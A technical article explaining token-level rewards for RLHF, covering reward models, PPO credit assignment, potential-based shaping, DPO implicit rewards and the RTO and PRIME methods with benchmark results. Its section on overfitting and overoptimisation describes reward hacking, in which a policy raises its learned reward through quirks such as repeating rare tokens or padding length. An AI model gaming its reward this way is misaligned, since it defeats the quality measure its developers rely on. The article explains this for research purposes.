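# Token-level rewards for aligning language models: how the methods compare and where they overfit

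## What does standard RLHF reward, and what changes when every token is scored?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In the standard form, a second model learns from those judgements to score whole answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A 500-word answer with one false sentence gets a single score, which does not show where the error is. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to score smaller pieces, down to individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They hope this will make training faster and more precise. The risk is that training then has many more scores to raise, some of which may have little to do with quality.

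### From preference pairs to a training objective

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the pipeline into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example instructions and answers so that it follows requests. They then collect preference pairs, each with one prompt, two responses and an annotator's judgment of which is better, and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes responses to a separate set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to update the language model's weights. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

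In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and the actions are tokens. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

To turn verdicts into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. Under it, the chance that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x depends only on the difference between their rewards:

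P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Reward model training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs. If the model gives the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a score of zero has no special meaning. The usual reward model computes its score from its internal state at the last token, so its architecture produces only one score per response.

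The policy then trains on this reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the objective is to maximise the average, over prompts and over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets how strongly it is penalized. Without the penalty, training tends to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty is widely used, but how much it helps is not fully settled. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces such exploitation at a given distance from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that, at a given distance, the penalty raised the attainable learned reward but did not measurably improve the score from a separate "gold" reward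 model that stood in for human annotators.

### Where PPO places the reward

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm of classical RLHF, uses a reward after every token, but the reward model gives only one per response. Open-source implementations therefore add the reward model's score at the last token and zero at every other token, as *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes. The KL penalty, by contrast, already splits into one term per token, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

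Suppose a model answers the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with "The capital is Sydney". Each word is one token, and a fifth token ends the response. The reward model gives the response −2, and β is 0.1. The policy gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and the reference model gives it 0.24, so the log-ratio is about 0.5. The table adds invented log-ratios for the other tokens and, in its last two rows, an invented token-level reward.

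| | The | capital | is | Sydney | end marker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to reference model | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| KL term | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Response-level score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Score plus KL term | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −1.99 | −2.07 |
| Token-level score | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 | −2.20 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
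| Score plus KL term | +0.08 | +0.10 | −0.01 | −2.25 | +0.01 | −2.07 |

Standard PPO thus works with the reward vector (−0.02, 0.00, −0.01, −0.05, −1.99). Almost all of the penalty falls on the end marker, which has no bearing on the mistake. With token-level scores, the vector becomes (0.08, 0.10, −0.01, −2.25, 0.01), and the penalty falls on the incorrect word. The two vectors have the same total only because the invented scores add up to −2. Scores from a separately trained token-level reward model need not add up to that value.

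*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) writes the same objective slightly differently, with the reference model's log-probability as the per-token term and the policy's entropy as a separate bonus. The paper points out a contradiction between using a reward function that scores the response as a whole and optimising the policy token by token.

### The response as one action, or each token as an action

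There are two ways to state the problem formally. The first is the bandit formulation, named after the slot machine, where a player pulls one arm and collects one payoff. The prompt x is the situation, the complete response y is the single action, and r(x, y) is the payoff. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token responses, and each is a separate arm.

The alternative is to treat generation as a token-level Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because each one only appends the chosen token. Each token receives a reward r(s, a), and the process stops at the end marker or a length limit. Zhong et al. and Rafailov et al. both keep the Bradley-Terry model but replace a response's single score with the sum of its token rewards.

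If annotators prefer "The capital is Canberra" to "The capital is Sydney", their preference fits the response-level and token-level rows of the table equally well, because both rows add up to −2. Preferences between whole responses constrain only the total reward, so dividing that total among the tokens requires a further assumption or another source of labels. The token-level formulation also doesn't introduce a new goal by itself. The state at the last token contains the entire response, so a score given only at that token is a valid token-level reward.

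Researchers disagree about whether to treat each token as an action. Zhong and colleagues see a mismatch between the bandit view and PPO, an algorithm for problems with many steps, and propose fixing it by giving a reward at each step. They also cite Li and colleagues and Ahmadian and colleagues, who respond to the same mismatch by arguing for replacing PPO with something simpler, since the reward covers the whole response and the transitions are deterministic. Even with PPO, common practice leans towards treating the response as a whole. According to Lambert, because the reward concerns the quality of the complete text, virtually all implementations set the discount factor to 1, so that a reward 300 tokens away counts in full.

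### Credit assignment and the noise of a late reward

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO change the probability of each token the policy has sampled. For token aₜ in state sₜ, the gradient of log π(aₜ | sₜ) gives the direction of the change, and a multiplier sets its sign and size. If the multiplier is the response's total reward, a negative reward for the wrong answer "The capital is Sydney" makes every token less likely, including "The". Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens made the response good or bad.

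The standard tool for it is the value function V(s), the total future reward that the current policy can expect from state s. With a discount factor of 1, the advantage of a token is

A(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

or how much better the token turned out than the policy's average choice at that point. To see it at work, leave the KL terms aside and suppose that "The capital is Canberra" would score +2. Suppose too that the policy always opens with "The capital is" and then picks "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4. Every state before the city's name has the value 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, and the state after "Sydney" has the value −2. The five advantages are 0, 0, 0, −2.4 and 0.

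An exact value function can therefore identify the wrong word even when the reward arrives only at the end, so token-level rewards are worth the extra work to the extent that real value functions are inaccurate. They may often be inaccurate. In PPO, the value function is another large language model, trained alongside the policy to predict future rewards, and Lambert notes that research has not established best practices for training it.

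PPO also relies heavily on the value function. It commonly computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the value function's prediction errors over all later tokens, multiplying each error's weight by λ for every token of distance. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the final score has a weight of 0.08 in the advantage of a token 50 places earlier, and about 0.00004 for a token 200 places earlier. So the opening of a long response gets its credit almost entirely through the value function's estimates.

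Without a value function, a token's multiplier includes noise from later choices. In the example, the return after "The" is +2 or −2, depending on a choice three tokens later. Its standard deviation is 1.96, so an average over 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.2. If a different first word improved responses by 0.1 on average, 100 samples would be too few to detect it. Longer responses contain more later choices, and each adds noise to the multiplier of every earlier token. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, reduces the noise without biasing the update, but every token in a response still gets the same multiplier.

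What sets PPO apart from simpler policy-gradient methods, besides the value function, is a limit on the size of each update. With ρ for the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the version that wrote the sample, PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip holds ρ inside the stated range. Once a token's probability has moved by more than the fraction ε in the intended direction, the gradient for that token vanishes. Many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch. The ratio is then still 1, and the limit never comes into play.

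Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the result as its advantage. Suppose four responses score 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the last gives the wrong answer, "Sydney". The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so each token of a correct response gets +0.58 and each token of the wrong one gets −1.73. All four responses open with "The", so its three positive advantages cancel its negative one. Averaging therefore assigns some token-level credit, but only where responses share their beginnings, and long responses soon diverge. When all responses in a group score the same, their rewards provide no training signal. GRPO can also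 use rewards for individual reasoning steps, in which case a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow.

### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards along the way to help a learner is an old practice in reinforcement learning, under the name of shaping, and it can go wrong by making some other behaviour the most profitable one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that cannot do so. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. For a step from state s to state s′, as Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes the formula, add

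F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same. They also proved a converse: apart from rescaling, any other transformation of the reward may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the task.

The five-token response shows why. Let s₀ be the prompt, s₁ the prompt plus "The", and so on to the finished response s₅, with γ = 1. The added rewards sum to

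(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + (Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)) + (Φ(s₅) − Φ(s₄)) = Φ(s₅) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If Φ is zero for every finished response, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the prompt alone. This shifts the total reward of every response to that prompt by the same constant, whatever the response's length, so every policy's expected reward shifts by that constant too. The KL penalty doesn't change, so the same policy still maximizes the objective.

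We can use the value function from the example as the potential: 0.4 for s₀ to s₃, then −2 after "Sydney" or +2 after "Canberra", and 0 at the end. Shaping then moves the reward from the last token to the city name. The response-level vector for "Sydney", (0, 0, 0, 0, −2), becomes (0, 0, 0, −2.4, 0), and the one for "Canberra" becomes (0, 0, 0, 1.6, 0). The gap between the two answers stays at 4.

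*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a potential of 0 at the final state as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. If the potential of the finished "Sydney" response were 5 instead of 0, its total would be 2.6 against 1.6 for "Canberra", so the wrong answer would score higher. Rewards that lack the potential form can cause a similar problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a repeated bonus per step can favour longer episodes. For example, a bonus of 0.1 per token would raise the total of a wrong 50-token answer to 3, above the 2.5 of the correct five-token answer.

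Invariance concerns the best policy, which no training run reaches, so it does not establish how shaping affects training along the way. *RED* (2024), which presents a method for dividing a response's score among its tokens, proves that potential-based shaping leaves each token's advantage unchanged, and therefore the direction of the policy gradient too. Shaping lowers the expected return from a state by Φ(s) whichever token comes next, so the difference between a token's expected return and the average stays the same. Taken literally, the result means that shaping has no effect when advantages are exact, and any benefit must come from the errors in estimated advantages.

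Wiewiora proved that in Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimated future reward for every action in every state, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with estimates higher by Φ(s). Much the same holds for PPO, since adding F to the reward has the same effect on the prediction errors as replacing V with V + Φ. Shaping therefore helps the value function learn if the potential is good and hinders it if the potential is poor. Wiewiora also notes that in tasks where the learner must reach a goal, estimates that start too low can make the search take exponentially long.

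Published accounts disagree about whether the standard guarantee for potential-based shaping holds when the potential changes during training, as it would if a token-level scorer kept learning alongside the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that it does. *Length Value Model* (2026), which derives a potential from predictions of how much text is still to come, recommends a fixed potential because the guarantee no longer applies directly to a changing one. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because if the potential stays fixed while the algorithm scores one batch of responses, the shaping terms cancel within each response and favor no response over another. The rewards still shift between batches, however, and the value function has to keep adjusting to them.

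### Overfitting, hacking and overoptimisation

These terms name different faults, though writers on RLHF often use them interchangeably. Reward-model overfitting arises before any policy is trained, when the reward model learns to rely on features of its training pairs that don't track quality elsewhere. If most of the chosen responses in a small dataset opened with "Certainly", a reward model could learn to reward the word itself. Testing the model on new preference pairs reveals the fault. InstructGPT's developers encountered a version of it. Their annotators ranked up to nine responses per prompt, and nine responses yield 36 closely related pairs. Shuffling these pairs into the dataset as if they were independent made the reward model overfit, so the developers kept each prompt's pairs together in one batch. Most developers now also train the reward model for only one pass over the preference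 data.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what the reward was meant to measure. In Lambert's example, a policy repeats rare tokens because a quirk of reward-model training gives them high scores. Hacking does not require overfitting in the ordinary sense. A reward model can rank held-out pairs well and still give very wrong scores to text unlike those pairs, and training a policy to score higher will move it towards such text.

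Overoptimisation is a stage of training in which the learned reward still rises while true quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define it in nearly those terms in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Lambert illustrates its onset with an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimised a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second. The test is lenient because both models learned from the same pool of preferences and could share its biases.

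Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where a model fails on new examples of the right task, from overoptimisation, where a policy succeeds at the wrong task. The distinction is less clear in practice. Aouad and colleagues find that the amount of preference data limits how far a policy can usefully move from the reference model, so training a reward model on limited preference data is one cause of overoptimisation.

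Since true quality can't be observed directly, studies of token-level rewards commonly report results on public benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, a strong language model compares a policy's answers to general instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Because such judges tend to favour longer answers, the length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if the answers were equally long. Arena-Hard makes the same kind of comparison on difficult prompts from real users. RewardBench instead tests reward models, measuring how often they give the better of two responses a higher score. Because its pairs are fixed, it can reveal overfitting but not which flaws in the reward model a policy would find and exploit.

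## Does a model trained on whole-response preferences already contain token rewards?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy yields a number for every token, even though the training data has no token-level labels. Several methods use these numbers as token-level rewards, but it is less clear how well they identify the tokens that made a response good or bad.

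### From the KL penalty to a reward per token

DPO starts from the objective of standard RLHF, the reward minus β times the log-ratio between the policy π and the reference model π₀. For any fixed reward, exactly one policy maximises that objective:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives only two answers to the question about Australia's capital: "The capital is Canberra" with probability 0.76 and "The capital is Sydney" with probability 0.24. Their rewards are +2 and −2. The weights are 0.76 × e² = 5.62 and 0.24 × e⁻² = 0.03, so Z is 5.65, and the optimal policy answers "Canberra" with probability 0.994 and "Sydney" with probability 0.006.

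With real responses nobody can compute Z, because the sum has too many terms. DPO avoids the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the loss for training a reward model, with the policy π in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂:

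−log σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) )

Zhong and colleagues spell out the equivalence: a policy that minimises this loss is the optimal policy for the reward that best fits the same preference data. The scaled log-ratio inside the loss is the implicit reward. Like the KL penalty, it splits into one term per token:

β log( π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

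Each term compares a token's probability in the trained model with its probability in the reference model. Zhong and colleagues trained their DPO model with β = 0.1, so a token whose probability fell from 0.24 in the reference model to 0.06 in the trained model gets a reward of 0.1 × log(0.06 / 0.24) = −0.14. A token whose probability doubled gets +0.07.

### What the derivation leaves open

So far the split is only arithmetic, because the derivation began with a single reward for the whole response. Rafailov and colleagues repeated it for a response whose reward is a sum of token rewards r(s, a). They found that the optimal policy satisfies

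β log( π\*(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

where s′ is the state after the token and V\* is the value function of the optimal policy, with the KL penalty included. The two value terms have the form of potential-based shaping. The implicit reward therefore equals the true token reward only up to a shaping term, which leaves the best policy unchanged but can alter the number on any single token.

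In the example, one true reward function could give +2 or −2 at the city's name, and another could give the same amount at the end marker. Both have the same optimal policy and so the same implicit rewards: −3.73 for "Sydney", +0.27 for "Canberra" and 0 for every other token. The gap between the answers is still 4. The two functions are indistinguishable from preferences alone, but this may not matter for credit assignment, since the implicit reward is the token's advantage under the optimal policy, and in both cases the penalty falls on "Sydney", the wrong word.

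That reading assumes that DPO has found the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio can represent any token-level reward up to shaping, but they add that the training data determines how close the learned advantages come to the true ones. If the data covered every possible response, the sum of the token rewards in each response would be enough to determine how that sum is divided among the tokens, because the sums would fix the probability of every response and hence of every next token. But real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt. If the chosen response is "Canberra" and the rejected one is "It is Sydney", the loss falls just as far whether the model makes the opening "It" unlikely or makes "Sydney" unlikely after "It is". Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, call such token credits "weakly identified".

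The sign of an implicit reward is also easy to misread, because its average depends on which model chooses the tokens. At any point in the text, the average is never positive over the reference model's choices and never negative over the trained model's. In the example, the averages at the city's name are −0.69 and +0.25. Rafailov and colleagues use the reference-model average to explain why DPO often lowers the probability even of chosen responses when developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on them. In reinforcement learning, a policy that still resembles the reference model loses a little reward on an average token and can gain by stopping early, whereas one that resembles the DPO model gains a little reward per token and can gain more by writing longer responses.

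There is little direct evidence on how well DPO assigns credit to individual tokens. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and planted two errors, a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The implicit rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere, a result they describe as qualitative. By contrast, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO's token rewards were imprecise on a pair of responses to a number-sorting question, while a modified version, DPO-BMC, gave more credit to decisive phrases such as "descending order". Each result is a single example that supports its paper's argument. DPO and DPO-BMC chose the preferred response in similar shares of held-out pairs,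 72.2% and 73.6%, so accuracy on pairs reveals little about accuracy on tokens.

The token rewards also shift during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) compared the size of each token's implicit reward at successive checkpoints with its final size. The overall ranking of tokens moved steadily towards the final ranking, but the top fifth of tokens at those checkpoints had limited overlap with the final top fifth. A developer who stopped training earlier would therefore have singled out partly different tokens.

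Rafailov and colleagues also tested the implicit reward by searching for responses that score highly on it. Their equations imply that the most probable response under a DPO policy is the one with the highest reward, KL penalty included. Beam search approximates the search for that response by keeping several partial responses at each step. With five beams, summaries beat human-preferred ones 10 to 15% more often, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the win rate dropped and the summaries became far longer, which the researchers interpret as overoptimisation. Search can therefore overoptimise an implicit reward even without further training.

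### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues turned the implicit reward into a training signal for PPO and called the method Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). It first trains a DPO model on the preference pairs and freezes it. The policy then starts from the reference model and writes responses to a batch of prompts. Both frozen models compute the probability of every token in those responses, which gives the token rewards, and PPO updates the policy. The cycle repeats with new prompts. The reward for token t is

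β₁ log( π_DPO(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ) ) − β₂ log( π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ) )

with every probability conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. At the last token, RTO adds β₃ R(x, y), where R is the score from an ordinary response-level reward model. In the main experiments, β₁ was 0.05, β₂ was 0.01 and β₃ was 1. The first coefficient scales the implicit reward, the second is the usual KL penalty, and the third weights the response-level score.

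Suppose the DPO model has cut the probability of "Sydney" from 0.24 to 0.06, while the current policy has raised it to 0.40. The token's reward is then 0.05 × (−1.39) − 0.01 × 0.51 = −0.07. This is much smaller than a response-level score of −2, but it is assigned directly to the wrong word, and a long response can add up hundreds of such terms.

The formula for the optimal policy shows what the implicit reward would do on its own. Without R, the best policy is proportional to

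π₀(y | x) · ( π_DPO(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )^(β₁/β₂)

If β₁ and β₂ were equal, reinforcement learning would only reproduce the DPO model. At RTO's settings the exponent is 5, so a response that DPO made twice as likely becomes 32 times as likely before normalisation. The token rewards therefore amplify whatever DPO learned, including its mistakes. Zhong and colleagues say they add R to stop responses from becoming extremely long or short, the two tendencies one would expect from the averages above.

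The RTO experiments started from a publicly available fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset covering general instructions. The table gives the results in per cent. The style-controlled version of Arena-Hard corrects for the judge's bias towards wordy answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena-Hard, plain |
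|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.22 | 8.58 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 12.23 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 20.20 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| RTO, rewards moved to sentence ends | 23.77 | 19.17 | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| RTO, all rewards paid at the end | 21.09 | 13.06 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| RTO, token rewards only shape the total | 27.52 | 21.69 | 19.2 | 19.9 |

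RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 on style-controlled Arena-Hard. When Zhong and colleagues trained both methods on fractions of the data, RTO matched PPO on AlpacaEval 2 with about an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO levelled off. SimPO, the best method without reinforcement learning on AlpacaEval 2, came within 1.5 points of RTO. TDPO, which applies preferences token by token without reinforcement learning, scored 20.13 on the same benchmark.

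The 7.5-point difference between RTO and PPO combines the effect of token-level rewards with the effects of a different response-level reward and a different value function. PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which also served as the starting point for its value function. RTO used a 1-billion-parameter model for both purposes, alongside the 8-billion-parameter DPO model.

The ablations in the last three rows are better controlled. They keep RTO's models and change where the rewards fall. Giving the same total reward at the end of the response lowered the score by 5.9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on style-controlled Arena-Hard. Splitting it across the ends of sentences lowered the scores by 3.2 and 1.3. On Arena-Hard, the version with the whole reward at the end of the response did worse than ordinary PPO, so RTO's smaller models were no advantage there.

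The most informative run is in the last row, where the sum of the implicit rewards was subtracted at the final token so that the total equaled the response-level score. This is potential-based shaping, with the potential of a partial response equal to the running sum of its implicit rewards and the potential of a finished response equal to zero. Performance stayed about the same, slightly higher on one measure and slightly lower on three. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward helps mainly as shaping and that its contribution to the total matters little.

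Shaping can help only where estimated advantages are wrong, so the result is consistent with the setup, which used a small value function and λ = 0.95. A better value function might have produced part of the gain without token rewards, but the experiments include no shaping run with an 8-billion-parameter value function.

A smaller experiment on Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to DPO's in 61% of comparisons. The figure was 67% against PPO and also 67% against a version of RTO that gives the rewards at the end of the summary. Each percentage comes from 100 comparisons, so the standard error is about 5 points and the lead over DPO is uncertain.

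### A proof that assumes ideal token rewards

Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for token-level rewards. A learner has to find the best response of H tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of A tokens, by submitting responses and seeing their rewards. With response-level rewards, it may have to try all A^H responses. They prove that with token-level rewards, A^min(ξ+1, H) attempts are enough if an ideal policy gives some response a probability of at least A^(−ξ). In their example, with two possible tokens, three positions and ξ = 1, the learner needs at most four attempts instead of eight.

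The proof assumes that each token's reward is the log-probability the ideal policy assigns to it. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a response's running total can never rise. Once an opening is too improbable, the learner can discard every response that begins that way. For instance, if "Sydney" has probability 0.006, its reward is −5.1, and no later token can make up the loss. This doesn't hold for token-level rewards in general, because a good continuation can outweigh a bad start. A reward given only at the last token would not shorten the search.

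The proposition thus shows how much a very informative signal can help, but that signal comes from the policy that training is supposed to find. A DPO model provides a rough substitute, whose errors the proof does not cover. The bounds are also far from practical numbers of attempts. If the ideal policy gave each token of its best 200-token response a probability of 0.5, and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, the bound would fall from about 10⁹⁴⁰ attempts to about 10⁶⁵. Real training is feasible because it starts from a model that already writes sensible text. A second theorem bounds the error of an idealised RTO, but it assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and the idealised version subtracts a penalty for uncertainty that the practical algorithm omits.

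### Implicit rewards from right-or-wrong labels

Mathematical reasoning allows a test that chat data can't provide, because a program can check each final answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) used these checks instead of preference pairs in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They kept the log-ratio as the score of a solution and trained the model so that the sigmoid of the score predicts whether the answer is correct. Splitting the score as in DPO then gives the token and step scores.

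Yuan and colleagues prove that this works for any training loss, in the following sense. The running sum of the implicit rewards after t tokens equals

β log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model might complete the response. They describe this as an exact expectation of the outcome reward. But r(y) here is the model's own score for the finished response, and the equation holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the scores of partial responses are consistent with the scores of complete ones. It does not guarantee that either set is right.

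The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They then used the models to pick the best of several solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Accuracy averaged 50.4% with the DPO loss and 48.4% with right-or-wrong labels. A version of Math-Shepherd, which labels every step by sampling many continuations, reached 47.8% and needed about 39 times as much computation as the model trained on right-or-wrong labels. Choosing by the starting model's probabilities, with no reward training, already gave 45.8%.

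The models that were good at scoring were also worse at solving problems than the starting model. The starting model solved 45.2% of the test problems on its own, but it solved only 25.8% after DPO training for use as a reward model and 28.6% after training on right-or-wrong labels. By the derivation above, the policy that maximises a frozen implicit reward, with a KL penalty of the same strength β, is the reward model itself. Training a policy to convergence against the DPO-trained model's reward would therefore have lowered its accuracy to about 26%. An implicit reward model uses the same probabilities for writing and scoring, which is one argument for training a separate token-level reward model.

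*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the problem by updating the reward model throughout training. Its method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one fine-tuned model, which serve as the policy, the reward model and the reference model. In each round the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard, computes the token rewards and uses the checked answers to update the reward model. A token's advantage adds the implicit rewards from that token onwards to the correctness of the whole answer, each measured relative to the other solutions to the same problem. PPO's clipped update then adjusts the policy. At the start the reward and reference models are identical, so every token reward is zero and the policy learns from correctness alone.

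Cui and colleagues added PRIME to four algorithms for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 training steps. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method. RLOO, the default in PRIME, subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Algorithm | Correctness only | With PRIME |
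|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

With RLOO, PRIME matched the correctness-only run's final training reward in 40% of the steps, hence the reported 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency. That gain doesn't account for the extra computation in each PRIME step, which also runs and updates a second 7-billion-parameter model. PRIME's average rose to 43.9 after 592 steps, but the correctness-only run stopped at 240, so there is no correctness-only result to compare with the later figure.

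One ablation raises doubts about how much of this gain comes from token-level credit. Cui and colleagues compared two uses of the implicit reward on top of REINFORCE. Let v(t) be the running sum of implicit rewards before token t and v(y) the sum over the whole response. Using the implicit reward as a baseline, in place of a value function, gives the token an advantage of correctness − v(t). Using it as a reward gives correctness + v(y) − v(t). The two differ only by v(y), which is the same for every token in the response. Average accuracy was 36.0 for plain REINFORCE, 36.6 with the baseline and 37.8 with the reward. The baseline version's small lead over plain REINFORCE comes entirely from solving three more problems on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. Most of the gain therefore appeared only when the response-level term v(y) was included.

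In RTO's ablation, by contrast, RTO kept its full advantage when the implicit reward left the total reward unchanged. The choice of λ may explain the difference. RTO ran PPO with λ = 0.95, which keeps a late score from reaching early tokens. PRIME's comparison used λ = 1, so every token received full credit for a correct answer and the placement of rewards mattered less. Both findings rest on few runs, RTO's in chat and PRIME's in mathematics.

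The evidence for updating the reward model is more consistent. Cui and colleagues also trained a reward model in advance on 500,000 additional solutions. When they kept it frozen, its accuracy at distinguishing the policy's correct solutions from its wrong ones fell during training, while the accuracy of the updated models rose. Even with updates, the pretrained reward model led to worse policies than one that started as a copy of the fine-tuned model. The researchers suspect a reward model is less affected by shifts in the data if it has seen only the current policy's solutions.

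An outside comparison found a smaller benefit. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with three random seeds per method. PRIME succeeded in 81.5% of tasks, GRPO in 80.1% and RLOO in 77.4%, with standard deviations between 1 and 2 points, so PRIME's lead over GRPO is within the noise. Liu and colleagues argue that token rewards are too fine-grained for long tasks and add variance. Their method computes one log-ratio for each action, including the agent's reasoning, and succeeded in 86.5% of tasks.

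Gao and colleagues attribute the weakness to the training target and keep the log-ratio. Their reward model, IPVRM, learns to predict from every partial solution whether the final answer will be correct, using the average log-ratio per token up to that point. It needs only the labels that PRIME uses. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in mathematical solutions, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 39.1 on F1, a measure that balances two kinds of accuracy. Training with DPO gave a score of 27.8, and training with right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions gave 25.4. The three methods were much closer at picking the best complete solution, scoring 28.1%, 25.1% and 26.3% in the same order. Whole-response training was thus nearly as good for ranking solutions but much worse for locating errors.

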